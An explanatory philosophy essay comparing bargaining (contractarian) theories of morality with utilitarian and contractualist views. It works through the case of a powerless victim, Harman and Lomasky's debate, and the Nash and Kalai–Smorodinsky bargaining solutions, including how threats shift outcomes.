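# Morality as a Bargain between Parties with Power, and the Objection from Suffering

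## Two accounts of why hurting someone is wrong

Philosophers disagree about why moral rules bind people. On the bargaining view, the rules are the terms of an actual, implicit or hypothetical bargain among parties who have some power to help or harm one another. The best-known form of this view is contractarianism, in which the parties know who they are and seek only their own ends. Thomas Hobbes founded that tradition in the seventeenth century, and David Gauthier gave it its most complete modern statement in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Impartial utilitarians, among them Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, hold instead that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, counting everyone's welfare equally. The two approaches recommend much the same conduct in most of ordinary life, because most people can repay a kindness or an injury, but they disagree about how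 to treat those who can repay neither.

Suppose a strong man and a weak man live together on a remote farm, with nobody else there, and on most evenings the strong man torments the weak one because it amuses him. The weak man cannot fight back, leave or call for help, and he does no work that the strong man wants done. Nobody else knows he is there, so nobody will avenge him or think worse of the strong man. What, if anything, is wrong with what the strong man does?

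A utilitarian compares what the strong man does with what he could have done. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Consequentialism and Utilitarianism* (2014), the right course is the one that most increases the total happiness in the world and decreases the total pain. Tormenting the weak man for an evening gives the strong man a little amusement and causes the weak man a great deal of terror and pain. An evening of cards would have been far better, so the torment is wrong. The weak man's inability to retaliate does not count, except perhaps by making his terror worse. The strong man's amusement does count, and some critics find that bad enough by itself. The political philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons, since a large enough gain to some can in principle outweigh the ruin of others, though on the farm the strong man's gain is far too small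 to do so.

A contractarian begins with what each man gets if they agree on nothing. The strong man can spend his evenings tormenting the weak man for amusement, without fear of reprisal. A rule against tormenting would end the amusement and give him nothing in return, so he has no reason to agree to it, and no bargain between them will include it. On the strictest reading, he therefore breaks no moral rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* lists this among the serious problems for the theory, because on contractarian premises it is irrational to treat truly powerless people as equals when the arrangement is not to everyone's advantage. If the weak man had a brother with a rifle, or were the only one who could mend the pump, the strong man would have reason to accept the rule, although an evening of torment would hurt the weak man just as much as before.

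### What bargaining power is

A pay negotiation between a cook and a restaurant owner illustrates the terms that bargaining theorists use. Each person's *utility* measures how strongly they prefer one result to another for any reason, whether money, free Sundays or spite. It may not match how well the person's life goes, so *welfare* is the better word for what utilitarians add up. The *disagreement point* is what each is left with if the talks fail. For a cook with savings and a second offer, that means a month short of money and then a new job, but for a cook without either whose rent is due on Friday, it means eviction.

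The cook with rent due will accept a lower wage, even though she cooks just as well. She has less *bargaining power*, which is whatever gets a party better terms. It comes mainly from being able to do well without a deal, but also from being able to hurt the other side. The cook can walk out on the busiest night of the year, and the owner can tell every other kitchen in town that she steals. If nothing constrains such moves, the outcome may follow what Rawls called "to each according to his threat advantage", a principle hardly anyone would call moral. Gauthier therefore excluded from the starting position anything a party had gained by making others worse off. Even then, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, unequal natural talents could again allow some parties to dominate others. The weak man on the farm has neither kind of power, and his tormentor's disagreement point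 is to keep the life he already enjoys.

### Contractarianism is not contractualism

Contractualists hold that moral rules are those nobody could reasonably reject, or that all would choose under fair conditions. In the leading version, set out by T. M. Scanlon in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject, as a basis for informed and unforced agreement, would forbid it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, a person who objects to a burden must withdraw the objection if every alternative would put a heavier burden on somebody else. A strong man who enjoys tormenting a weak man could object that a ban would deprive him of his amusement, but he must give way because the weak man's pain is a heavier burden. His strength does not help him, since the test does not consider what he could gain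 by holding out.

So the contractualist condemns the torment, while the strict contractarian sees nothing wrong with it. They differ over why anyone should care about justifying their conduct to others. For a contractarian, the reason is strategic, because people who can justify their conduct get others to do what serves their interests. That reason disappears when the others can do nothing for them. A contractualist thinks that caring about justification is part of being a moral agent at all.

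In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon calls the name "contractualism" unfortunate because it suggests that morality rests on some agreement. On his account, it rests on the reasons individuals have to accept or reject principles. He describes his kind of justification as "interactive", meaning that whether one person has sufficient reason to reject a principle depends on the reasons of people in other positions. He says Gauthier's kind is not interactive. He makes the point at length about Gerald Gaus's related theory, in which other people's reasons count towards what can be justified to someone only if that person already cares about them or their probable conduct affects him. A single citizen who thinks the needy undeserving is then enough to defeat a duty to aid them.

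A defender of the bargaining view therefore cannot borrow contractualist results. Contractualists protect the weak man by assuming from the start that he has equal moral status. Rawls protects him with a veil of ignorance, behind which nobody knows which position he will occupy. A contractarian who adds such an assumption to protect him has brought in a moral norm from outside the bargain, and it is then unclear what the agreement adds.

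Contractualism also differs from utilitarianism. Scanlon compares complaints one person at a time, so many people's mild headaches cannot add up to outweigh one person's torture. He also bases moral status on the capacity to assess reasons, while utilitarians base it on the capacity for well-being and suffering. His theory therefore has difficulty accounting for creatures that can suffer but cannot reason, and he concedes that it covers only part of morality.

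### History, truth and self-interest

"Morality is a bargain" can mean several things, and its defenders sometimes assert more than one of them at once. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman wrote in *Justice and Moral Bargaining* (1983) that all of morality "consists in conventions that are the result of continual tacit bargaining". This is partly a historical claim that people of different powers and resources adjusted to one another until they had shared rules, much as sellers arrive at prices and employers reach understandings about wages. It is also a claim in metaethics, the study of what makes moral statements true, that morality consists in those conventions and nothing more. Gauthier's main claim is about rationality. He argues that self-interested agents have reason to comply with the terms of a suitable bargain, whether or not anyone ever made it. Moehler's *Contractarianism*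 (2020) accordingly treats moral conventionalism, which includes Harman's view, as a separate position from contractarianism.

The historical claim does not imply the others. Merchants may have haggled for centuries over the standard pound, but the heaviness of the grain did not depend on their haggling. Moral rules could likewise have come out of bargaining and still be right or wrong by a standard that no bargain set. Carole Pateman, in *The Sexual Contract* (1988), and Charles Mills, in *The Racial Contract* (1997), accept a good deal of bargaining history, but they condemn the agreements they describe, mostly implicit, by which men and white people secured their dominance over everyone else. The same caution applies to psychology. *Resource Rational Contractualism*, a work on moral cognition, takes up the idea that people should settle into the arrangements they would have reached in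 an idealized bargain. Human moral thinking may well be organized around finding such arrangements, but something else could still make an act wrong.

Harman allows people to judge another society by their own principles, and to use some of their principles to criticize other principles they hold, so he does not hold that a society's arrangements are just whenever they fit the principles it accepts. But his metaethical claim limits what people can say about someone who stands outside the agreement altogether. Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, examines Harman's example of an employee of Murder, Incorporated who cares nothing for people outside the gang and has orders to kill a bank manager called Ortcutt. Harman lets his readers call this man a criminal and a menace and send the police after him. But he thinks it would be a misuse of language to say that the man *ought not* to kill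 Ortcutt, because this implies that ordinary moral considerations carry some weight with him, and they carry none. The same reasoning applies to the strong man on the farm if he cares only for his evenings.

Lomasky replies that the remark makes sense and is merely useless to the killer. If someone told the killer that he has a job to do and ought to get on with it, he would agree, and if that sentence is well formed, so is its denial. One could also say "he ought not to kill Ortcutt" to a third person, such as an earnest believer in promises who wonders whether a contract to murder is binding, and this might change that person's mind. Blaming a car for running somebody over is senseless because a car cannot respond to moral reasons, but the killer understands moral claims and rejects them. Lomasky seems right about Harman's evidence from language. The metaethical claim may have other support,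 but the supposed oddity of telling an outsider what he ought to do gives it very little.

Gauthier's claim about rationality faces two other objections. David Hume pointed out that the consent of one's ancestors does not bind oneself, which is a problem for any theory that rests on a historical contract. Ronald Dworkin pointed out that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement. Gauthier answers that the contract is a thought experiment for discovering what practical rationality requires. He aims to generate morality "as a rational constraint from the non-moral premises of rational choice", a phrase Moore quotes in *Gauthier's Contractarian Morality*. Anita Superson has observed that even if he succeeds, he will have answered only the sceptic who asks "why should I be moral?", and not the amoralist, who denies that there are any true moral statements.

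A utilitarian can grant that a strong man without sympathy or fear may have no self-interested reason to stop. That would make his act permissible only if wrongness must always give the wrongdoer a selfish reason to stop, which is the point in dispute. Scanlon finds the question "Why be moral?" misleading because it covers only a person's reasons to comply with moral standards and leaves out the reasons to accept them as a limit on what one may demand from others. One can also ask what reason the weak man has to accept a morality that permits his torment. The contractarian has to answer that he has none, and that nobody loses anything if he refuses.

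### What it means to say that suffering is bad

The utilitarian's premise that suffering is bad is also ambiguous. It may mean that suffering is bad for the sufferer, that everyone has a reason to prevent it, or that it grounds a duty which others may enforce. Darwall (2007) distinguishes the last two with an example in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*. If someone has stepped on your foot, you might get him to move by letting him see that you are in pain, perhaps just by whimpering. If he sympathizes, he will see your pain as a bad state of affairs that he has a reason to end, as would anyone else in a position to end it. You might instead demand that he get off. In that case you claim an authority over him, and if he accepts the demand as valid, he also accepts that he is answerable to you.

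Darwall also imagines a man who is careful never to step on people's feet and gives this the greatest possible weight, but denies that anyone may demand it of him. He follows a norm, but in Darwall's view he does not respect anyone in doing so and cannot think of himself as morally obligated.

Mill, though a utilitarian, also tied duty to enforcement. He wrote that a duty may be exacted from a person as one exacts a debt, whether by law, by the opinion of others or by the person's own conscience. But he meant that someone may *rightfully* exact it, so a duty is "enforceable" in this sense even when nobody is able to enforce it, just as a creditor too frail to collect a debt is still owed it. A bargaining theorist will answer that the right to exact a duty comes from agreement, and that there was no agreement on the farm.

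The bargaining theorist can fully accept that pain is bad for the person who feels it, since the wish to avoid pain is one of the interests each party bargains for, but not that everyone has a reason to prevent it. On contractarian premises, a strong man has a reason to prevent a weak man's pain only if he cares about the weak man or has something to gain or fear. An enforceable duty not to cause pain can exist only between parties to a bargain that includes one. The agreement then grounds the duty, and the pain explains why somebody wanted the rule.

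That order of explanation is plausible for some wrongs. Scanlon gives the example of privacy. People have reason to want privacy whatever the conventions are, but they need conventions to settle what others may not watch or read, and more than one set of conventions would work. Some invasions of privacy are therefore wrong simply because they violate a reasonable established practice. Being hurt is different, he argues, because a person's reasons for objecting to it do not depend on anyone having accepted a principle against it. If so, a bargain may explain much of what is wrong with reading a neighbour's letters but very little of what is wrong on the farm.

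The utilitarian account also has a gap, because, Darwall argues, no premise about what state of the world would be desirable can by itself entail that anyone is obligated to do anything. He allows that utilitarianism can still be defended, but only by starting from some assumption about people's authority to make demands of one another. Even if the weak man's pain gives everyone a reason to end it, it doesn't follow that the strong man is accountable to anyone for stopping. A utilitarian may reply that the question of accountability can be settled later, since the pain would be no less bad if nobody had the standing to complain about it.

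## How people of unequal power arrive at shared moral rules

Hardly anyone remembers agreeing to moral rules, so if the rules came from bargaining, people must be able to reach terms without meeting, promising anything or noticing that they are bargaining. Harman's model for this is David Hume's comparison of a convention to two people rowing a boat. As Harman retells it in *Justice and Moral Bargaining*, each rower keeps adjusting to the other, without needing to speak, until they row at the same rate, usually between the rates each would have chosen. On his account, the tacit bargaining that produces moral rules works the same way, and the compromise keeps changing.

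In *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015), the Spanish edition of a paper he published in English in 1975, Harman says that people have an agreement when each of them intends to follow some plan or set of principles on the understanding that the others intend to follow it too. He counts habits as intentions, so a person can be party to the agreement without formally agreeing or giving it much thought. The agreement lasts as long as people keep these intentions, and those who never had them are outside it. Hume gave much the same account of justice in his *Treatise*. Returning a fortune to a miser does the public no good and may ruin the honest man who does it, but everyone gains from a general practice of respecting property, so each person is willing to respect it in the expectation that others will do the same.

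People bargain because their different interests give them different conditional intentions. A shepherd may be willing to leave other people's flocks alone if they leave his alone, while a man with no sheep wants some mutton in return. Each gives way a little until their intentions fit together. Hume's rowers have equal power, but the example can be changed to make them unequal. If one is rowing for exercise and the other has to reach a doctor before dark, the second will do most of the adjusting.

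### Why harming is worse than not helping

Harman's main evidence is a puzzle about ordinary moral opinion. Most people think a doctor should save as many patients as he can, but must not cut up one healthy patient to give the organs to five others who will otherwise die. They take the duty not to harm more seriously than the duty to help. This is hard to explain if moral feeling is simply sympathy, because there are five people to sympathize with on one side and only one on the other.

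Harman explains why the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to help by asking what each party would accept. Rich and poor, strong and weak would all be better off if everyone tried not to harm anyone else, so all of them can accept a strict rule against harm. But the rich and strong resist a rule that everyone must do as much as possible for people in need, because they would supply most of the help and get little back. The poor and weak would like that rule to be as strict as possible. They compromise on a duty to help that is weaker than the duty not to harm. Harman stresses that he is explaining this feature of morality and not endorsing it.

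Harman finds further support in the conviction that everyone has an inalienable right to self-defence. Following Hobbes, he points out that people know they would fight for their lives if society ever threatened them, whatever they had decided beforehand. They cannot sincerely intend to do what they know they will not do, so they cannot be party to an agreement not to defend themselves. Harman adds that a bargaining theorist can take over any explanation a utilitarian gives, by supposing that the parties considered utility when they bargained. This advantage is doubtful, because if the parties may care about anything, a theorist can derive almost any rule from their bargaining, and the existence of a rule is then weak evidence that anyone bargained for it.

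Loren Lomasky and Harman debated this theory in the *Journal of Libertarian Studies*. Lomasky attacked it in 1979, and Harman defended it in *Moral Relativism as a Foundation for Natural Rights* (1980). In *Relativism and Rights*, his reply in the same issue, Lomasky objects that Harman's bargainers seem to value only their own physical and economic well-being. Real people bring affections and moral convictions to any negotiation, so the result for selfish bargainers may not hold for an actual society.

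Even selfish bargainers might not arrive at this result. In his first article Lomasky asked why the rich would accept any duty to help, since even a weak duty of charity costs them something and they hardly ever need charity themselves. He also discussed a case from the philosopher Christopher New, in which one person is strong but poor and another is weak but rich. The weak person would gladly agree that neither should harm the other, but the strong one would refuse, because he has little to fear and could take the other's money. Harman answered that the rich can afford armies. Lomasky replied that the poor are usually the largest group in a society, and that their numbers also give them power.

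Lomasky's point about numbers helps Harman with the question about charity. If the poor are strong because they are many, the rich have reason to accept a modest duty to help in order to keep the peace. New's strong pauper is also worse off in a village than in a world of two people, because he has to live among other strong men and weak ones who can gang up on him. He therefore has some reason to want a ban on harm. But nobody can work out the exact terms of the bargain without knowing who could ally with whom, and Harman does not try to.

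Lomasky bases his own explanation on rights rather than bargaining. These rights, of the kind John Locke defended, protect each person's freedom to lead his own life. They can be violated in only a limited number of ways, so a person who plans ahead can be sure of violating none. A strict duty to help others, however, would leave people permanently on call, because there is no limit to the ways in which others may need help. Lomasky admits that he has only sketched this theory and has not shown it to be true.

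Harman could use the point about planning, because a promise is easier to make when people can predict what it will require of them. But that is true for everybody, including people of equal strength and wealth. The fact that the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to help is therefore some evidence that people shaped morality to suit their own plans, but weak evidence that they did so from unequal positions. If the duty to help grew stricter wherever the poor gained power, that would be stronger evidence of unequal bargaining.

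### Anger, allies and the spread of norms

Harman says little about how an intention spreads from a few people to a whole society. In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2022) suggests that people first learn to predict which acts will anger others if they find out, and which will anger those people's friends. Groups then develop norms, by open or unspoken agreement, that also require members to punish violators, for instance by gossiping about them or shutting them out. Powerful or prestigious people and coalitions have more say in what the norms are. Someone accused of a violation can dispute the facts, argue about what the norm means or call on allies.

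The outcome does not always suit those with the most power. In what Bostrom calls *norm invasion*, part of a group adopts a norm and spreads it by blaming chosen targets. Others join in because supporting the norm is better for them than resisting it, perhaps by making them look good, even if the group as a whole loses. Suppose a few families in a town stop beating their servants and refuse to dine with anyone who still does. Ambitious neighbours may stop too, although the servants have no more power than before.

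A group can also misjudge the consequences of a norm. Bostrom gives the example of "Help anyone in need!", which may serve a group well until the group meets large numbers of strangers it could easily help. By then, its members may also have acquired a norm of shaming anyone who points out a drawback of an existing norm.

These additions make the bargaining view more realistic but harder to test. Harman's simple version implies that moral rules will follow the parties' interests, weighted by their power. Bostrom's version implies only that rules tend to do so, and that a rule that plainly does not may have arisen through invasion or by mistake. The theory could therefore fit any rule unless someone traced how that rule actually spread.

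On Bostrom's view, a society's moral norms are the rules that would describe its members' reactions if those reactions were slightly idealized, mainly by correcting plain errors of fact and inconsistencies. He compares this to grammar. If people condemn a woman only because they are wrong about where she was on Tuesday, she has broken no moral norm. The idealization has to be slight because an accused person can often persuade her neighbours to correct a simple mistake, but she cannot make them much cleverer and have them reflect for a million years. If they would relent only after that, knowing it will not save her from their anger.

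Moral statements can therefore be true, and a majority can be wrong about them, but their truth still depends on a pattern of praise and blame. A utilitarian will object that slight idealization doesn't correct enough, because if people would still approve of some cruelty when they knew all the facts, that cruelty violates none of their norms. Bostrom does leave room for a "higher morality" that might condemn it. He also disagrees with contractarians who think one deal, real or hypothetical, fixes morality permanently. He describes a continuing negotiation in which influences grow and weaken, and institutions and even AI systems may take part alongside people.

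### Fairness as a choice among workable arrangements

People who all want to cooperate still have something to bargain about, because they can usually cooperate in many ways, and different ways suit different people. In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, the game theorist Ken Binmore (2006) shows this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to be a dove or a hawk. Two doves get 2 points each and two hawks get 1 each, but when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 3 and the dove gets 0. In a single round, each player does better as a hawk whatever the other does, so both end up with 1. This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player could gain by changing strategy alone.

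If two players interact repeatedly with no fixed end, and care enough about the future, each can keep the other cooperating by threatening to stop. The folk theorem of game theory implies that any feasible arrangement both prefer to not cooperating can then be an equilibrium. Choosing one is hard because the players will disagree about which is best. Binmore thinks fairness norms evolved to settle such choices without a fight when no dominant leader could settle them.

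His everyday example is a polite dinner party where a dish is in short supply. The guests divide it without discussion, and if someone asks, they all say that each person should take a fair share. But the amount each one takes depends partly on appetite and partly on the pecking order. A poor relation at an eighteenth-century table, there only on sufferance, would have been unwise to take too much.

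Psychologists have found in experiments that people who believe they are sharing fairly tend to divide the gains in proportion to how worthy they think each person is. Binmore suggests that this began with food-sharing inside families, where the weight given to each relative depended on how closely they were related. Under the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, for example, a person should care one eighth as much about a full cousin as about himself. People later extended the practice to strangers by treating them as honorary relatives, and society decided how close the relationship was. Because these weights depend on convention, they can shift, and Binmore argues that they will shift until the fair division matches the one the parties would reach in hard face-to-face bargaining. Someone with little bargaining power then gets a small share, and everyone, perhaps including him, thinks that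 is what he deserves.

If this is right, power affects both the rules people accept and their sense of who deserves what, and a widespread feeling that an arrangement is fair is weak evidence that nobody was under pressure. The experiments support the link between shares and perceived worth, but the slow drift towards the hard bargain is a theoretical prediction, and the family history is a conjecture about ancestors whose social contracts, as Binmore says, left no fossils.

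### The drowning child

The duty to rescue seems to be a counterexample to the view that morality is a bargain. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer imagines a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a pond and can save the child only by ruining his clothes. Nearly everyone thinks he must save the child, even though the child cannot bargain with him. Singer concludes that people in rich countries should make similar sacrifices for children in poor ones.

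Carl Shulman, who is quite sympathetic to utilitarianism, replies that the rescue is probably no sacrifice. Suppose the passer-by lives in a rich country and ruins a $1,000 suit. He gains a story that will impress his friends. The child's parents would have paid hundreds of thousands of dollars to save its life, and the child will probably earn millions. If they return even 1 per cent of $1 million over the years, in gifts, loans or help finding a job, he also receives $10,000.

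Shulman argues that a duty of easy rescue works like fire insurance. Nobody knows in advance whose child will fall into a pond, so most people expect to benefit from the duty, and they praise those who comply and blame those who don't. A rescuer may therefore gain from the rule even if he never gets anything back. This gives Harman a second answer to Lomasky's question about why the rich would accept any duty to help. It also suggests why many people feel less bound to help strangers abroad. People in rich countries already know that their children were not born in poor ones, so they have no reason to insure against that risk.

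Shulman's argument is about the origin of the conviction that one must save the drowning child, so it does not require the rescuer to have calculated anything. It weakens Singer's inference from the pond to foreign aid, because that conviction may come partly from mutual benefit. But few people would think the passer-by free to walk on even if the child were an orphan with an illness that would kill it within a year, and nobody would ever hear of the rescue. A bargaining theorist can plausibly reply that a habit formed in ordinary cases carries over to this one, but must then admit that people now condemn the passer-by for a reason that does not depend on repayment.

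### Infants and organs

Lomasky observes that infants are in a poor bargaining position, yet societies like ours treat killing them as one of the worst harms. Harman had said that the duty not to harm covers only certain harms. It does not forbid raising one's prices, for instance, even though this is against the customers' interests. Lomasky agrees, but asks why rich and poor bargainers would include infanticide among the harms it forbids.

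A moral bargain could protect infants because their parents love them and have bargaining power of their own. That explains a rule against killing other people's babies much better than it explains a rule protecting babies whose parents do not want them. Harman has a better answer. He thinks moral rules change not only through bargaining but also because people try to make their attitudes coherent, and a plan that forbids killing adults but allows killing infants looks arbitrary. He points out that people once found infanticide as acceptable as many now find abortion, and he credits the change largely to this pressure for coherence. The history supports his view, since anyone who thinks the protection of infants is obvious to every moral being has to explain why it came so late.

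But Harman also says that coherence has limited force. He uses it to explain why people object to cruelty to animals, and he thinks these attitudes are weak and wavering because no bargain stands behind them. The ban on infanticide, by contrast, is firm. Parental love and norm invasion may explain the difference. Even so, the explanation still depends heavily on infants' likeness to the people a rule already protects, and not on any power infants have.

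The objection about organs is more damaging, because the surgeon was Harman's own example. Lomasky notes that rich and poor run roughly the same risk of degenerative disease, so they should agree more easily on redistributing organs than on redistributing income. The arithmetic supports him. If five people need organs and a sixth is healthy, someone equally likely to be any of the six has a five in six chance of dying under a ban on taking the healthy person's organs, and a one in six chance under a rule that allows it. Selfish bargainers who did not know which of the six they would be should prefer to allow it.

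Harman could appeal to self-defence, since nobody can sincerely intend to submit if the surgeons choose him. But people could still agree that surgeons may take organs and that the chosen person may resist, much as Hobbes thought a sovereign could justly execute a man who was free to resist. Harman might instead say that the poor would never accept such a rule because the rich would bribe their way off the list of donors. That answer uses inequality, but it leads to the wrong result. Harman expects a compromise when one side gains from a rule and the other loses, yet the rule against cutting up patients for their organs is among the strictest moral rules.

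A more promising answer is that people would avoid hospitals, and more of them would die, if every healthy person who came in for a check-up had to wonder whether five other patients needed his organs. Rich and poor would both lose, so both could accept a strict ban on taking organs this way. This probably answers the objection to the bargaining view. But a utilitarian can give the same explanation, so the surgeon case no longer supports Harman's view in particular.

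### Explaining a rule and justifying it

Lomasky argues that if Harman is right about where the duties to help and not to harm came from, people who learned this would trust their convictions less. They had thought that harming someone was in itself worse than failing to help, but they would discover that the duty to help is weak only because the rich would not agree to a stronger one. Lomasky thinks it would be odd if morality rested on an agreement and yet people became less committed to it as soon as they saw the agreement clearly.

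Harman answered that this reaction assumes moral relativism is false. Lomasky accepts this but calls the defence circular. Harman had offered people's intuitions about harm and aid as evidence for relativism, so he cannot dismiss their intuition about unfair bargains merely because it conflicts with relativism.

Harman's earlier paper contains a better reply, based on the idea that a moral agreement can include a principle against forcing terms on people in a much inferior position. If ours does, we should expect the discomfort Lomasky describes, because people reached one part of the agreement in a way that another part condemns. Harman imagines a society where everyone, including the slaves, accepts hereditary slavery, but where other accepted principles imply that nobody should own slaves. A myth that slaves are subhuman may hide the contradiction. Once someone exposes the myth, the society's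 own principles give the owners a reason to free their slaves. So a bargaining theorist can take the intuition about unfair bargains seriously without appealing to any standard outside the agreement.

The reply works only where the agreement contains such a principle. Harman also imagines a slave society none of whose principles count against slavery. He thinks coherence would still count slightly against it, since it is arbitrary to treat people differently according to their birth. But habit and the owners' desires might outweigh that, and then the owners would have no reason to change unless the slaves rebelled or other societies threatened them. As with Ortcutt's killer, Harman thinks outsiders could call the society unjust but could not say that the owners were wrong to keep slaves.

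Harman could avoid this result if every group of bargainers would accept certain moral claims, and in 1980 he argued that relativism is the only plausible foundation for natural rights. Lomasky replies that if every rational and well-informed person has reason to accept a claim, then those reasons justify it and the bargaining is unnecessary.

Harman (1978) says in *What Is Moral Relativism?* that a moral demand applies to a person only if that person accepts it, or fails to accept it only through ignorance of the facts, a failure to think it through or a mental defect such as irrationality. If the poor learn why the duty to help is so weak and stop accepting it as a limit on what they may ask, they can ask for more. But a stricter duty would apply to the rich only if they would accept it once they knew the facts and had thought about them, and one of those facts is that it would cost them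 a great deal of money.

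## The mathematics of bargaining power and of equal weights

Harman says that rich and poor will compromise on a duty to help, but he does not say how strict that duty will be. *The Bargaining Problem*, by the mathematician John Nash (1950), gives an exact answer to such questions for two people. Nash assumed that both are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences, so if one gets better terms, the reason must lie in their options and tastes.

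### The Nash solution

Let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities that two parties would get from some agreement, and d₁ and d₂ their utilities at the disagreement point. The Nash solution is the agreement that makes this product as large as possible:

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

Each bracket is one party's gain from agreeing. If either party gains nothing, the product is zero.

Nash arrived at this rule by listing conditions that a solution should meet and proving that no other rule meets them all. The parties never settle for one agreement when another would give both of them more. If their situations are alike, they gain equally. If they would pick a certain agreement, they would still pick it after some of the other options were removed. And the result does not depend on the units used to measure either party's utility.

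The condition about units follows from how Nash measured utility. If a woman is indifferent between tea and an even chance of coffee or water, then tea lies halfway between coffee and water on her scale. Her choices among gambles determine the ratios between such gaps, but the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Doubling all her numbers leaves the preferences they represent unchanged, so it should not change the deal she gets.

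Suppose two parties have 100 units to divide, each unit is worth 1 to whoever gets it, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If party 1 takes x, the product of their gains is x(100 − x), which is largest when x is 50, so they split the units equally. Now suppose party 1 could get 40 elsewhere. The product becomes (x − 40)(100 − x), which is largest when x is 70, so they divide the units 70/30. Party 1 gets the 40 it could have had elsewhere, and the parties split the remaining 60 equally.

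Risk aversion also lowers a party's share. If party 2's utility is the square root of what he receives, each extra unit matters less to him the more he has, so he will accept a sure amount smaller than a gamble's average payoff. If neither side gets anything when talks fail, the Nash solution gives him only about 33 of the 100 units. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020) reaches a similar result without Nash's conditions. In its model, each player chooses how tough to be, and toughness always brings some risk that talks will break down. Two similar players split the gains equally, but a more risk-averse player gets less. Poor people often have good reason to avoid gambles, so poverty can weaken a bargainer even when the other side's fallback is no better.

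### A rival solution

Suppose party 2 can use at most 50 of the 100 units, perhaps because the rest would spoil before he could eat it. The Nash solution is still 50/50, because that division is still available and the limit rules out only divisions the parties would not have chosen. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky 1975) replaced one of Nash's conditions and derived a different rule. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each party gets the same fraction of the most he could have gained. Party 1 could have gained 100 and party 2 could have gained 50, so they get about 67 and 33, two thirds of the maximum for each. Gauthier's bargaining rule picks the same division when there are only two parties.

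*A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity* gives the motive for the change, which is that a party can lose under the Nash solution when the options improve. Suppose two business partners can have 75 each, or one can have 100 and the other nothing, or they can draw lots among these. The Nash solution is 75 each. Then they buy a machine that also lets the first partner have 100 and the second 70. Whatever the first partner gets, the second could now get at least as much as before. But 100 × 70 is more than 75 × 75, so the second partner's share falls to 70. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, both partners' shares rise to about 77.

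The Nash solution looks odd in the case of the machine, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution looks odd in the case of the food that spoils. In the food case, party 2 loses 17 units because he could not have eaten a larger quantity, even though he was never going to get that much. So someone who says that morality is what rational parties would agree to still has to say which theory of rational agreement he means. On both theories, however, the terms depend on the parties' options, and needing something badly does not get a party more of it.

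### An act worth 1 to A that costs B 100

Suppose A can do something that raises his own welfare by 1 unit and lowers B's by 100. Suppose also that B can give A something worth the same to both of them. A utilitarian bans the act because it lowers total welfare by 99.

Bargainers compare a ban with what happens if they fail to agree. Without an agreement A acts, so A gets 1 and B gets −100. If A gives up the act for a payment of p from B, A gets p and B gets −p. A's gain from the agreement is p − 1 and B's is 100 − p. Nash bargaining maximizes the product of these gains, which is largest when p is 50.5. So Nash bargaining also leads to a ban, but B pays A 50.5 for it.

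What B can pay also depends on what B owns:

| What B owns | What B pays | Result for A | Result for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5 or more | 50.5 | +50.5 | −50.5 |
| 5 | 5 | +5 | −5 |
| Less than 1 | No deal, and A acts | +1 | −100 |

If B owns 5, he pays all 5, because the product is still rising when the payment reaches that amount. He gets the ban cheaply because he has nothing more to give A. If B owns less than 1, he cannot match what the act is worth to A, so A goes ahead. In all three cases the act would hurt B equally, and a utilitarian would ban it.

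The limit of 1 assumes that A must give up the act entirely or not at all. Nash allowed parties to agree on gambles, so a B who owned half a unit could trade it for about a one-in-four chance that A holds back. B would need to own almost 2 units for the Nash solution to be a complete ban, and someone who owns nothing would still get no protection.

On these figures, a utilitarian would not care whether B paid 50.5 or nothing, because the payment moves welfare from B to A and leaves the total unchanged. He could still object, on grounds the figures don't include, that people who can charge for restraint will look for ways to be dangerous, or that money usually matters more to someone who has little of it.

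The result also depends on what happens by default. Nash's 1950 paper considered only cases in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without consent, but A can hurt B without B's consent. If A needed B's permission, he would have to offer at least 100 for something worth 1 to A, so he would not act and B would pay nothing, however poor B was. When Gauthier excludes advantages that a party gained by making others worse off, he chooses a default closer to one in which A needs permission. The choice of default determines who pays and, when B is poor, whether B gets hurt, so a contractarian needs a reason for it that does not assume that A should leave B alone.

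### Threats

A does not have to enjoy the act to profit from the threat of it. Suppose he would lose 1 by doing it instead of gaining 1. If B believes that A will do it anyway unless paid, B's gain from a deal is still 100 − p, A's is now p + 1, and B pays 49.5, which is only 1 less than before.

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to situations of this kind, in which the parties can make threats. When two parties divide 100 units that each values equally, party 1's share is

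50 + (d₁ − d₂)/2

provided that there is enough to divide. Party 1 therefore does equally well by raising his own disagreement payoff by 40 or by lowering the other party's by 40, and gets 70 either way. Even a threat that would cost him 10 is worth making if it would cost the other side 50, because the difference between d₁ and d₂ is again 40. The difficulty is to be believed, since once the talks have failed he gains nothing by carrying out a threat that hurts him. A reputation for spite helps, and so does a way of committing himself in advance.

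John Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, thought this made bargaining theory useless as an analysis of fairness. His example came from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, who had used game theory to divide playing time between Matthew, a trumpeter, and Luke, a pianist. Matthew would rather they both played at once than that neither did, while Luke would rather have silence. Matthew can therefore tolerate a failure to agree better than Luke can, and Braithwaite's analysis gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls then supposes that Matthew plays jazz drums, Luke plays violin sonatas, and Matthew does not care whether Luke plays or not. Luke then has nothing to offer Matthew, so on this analysis it is fair for Matthew to drum whenever he likes.

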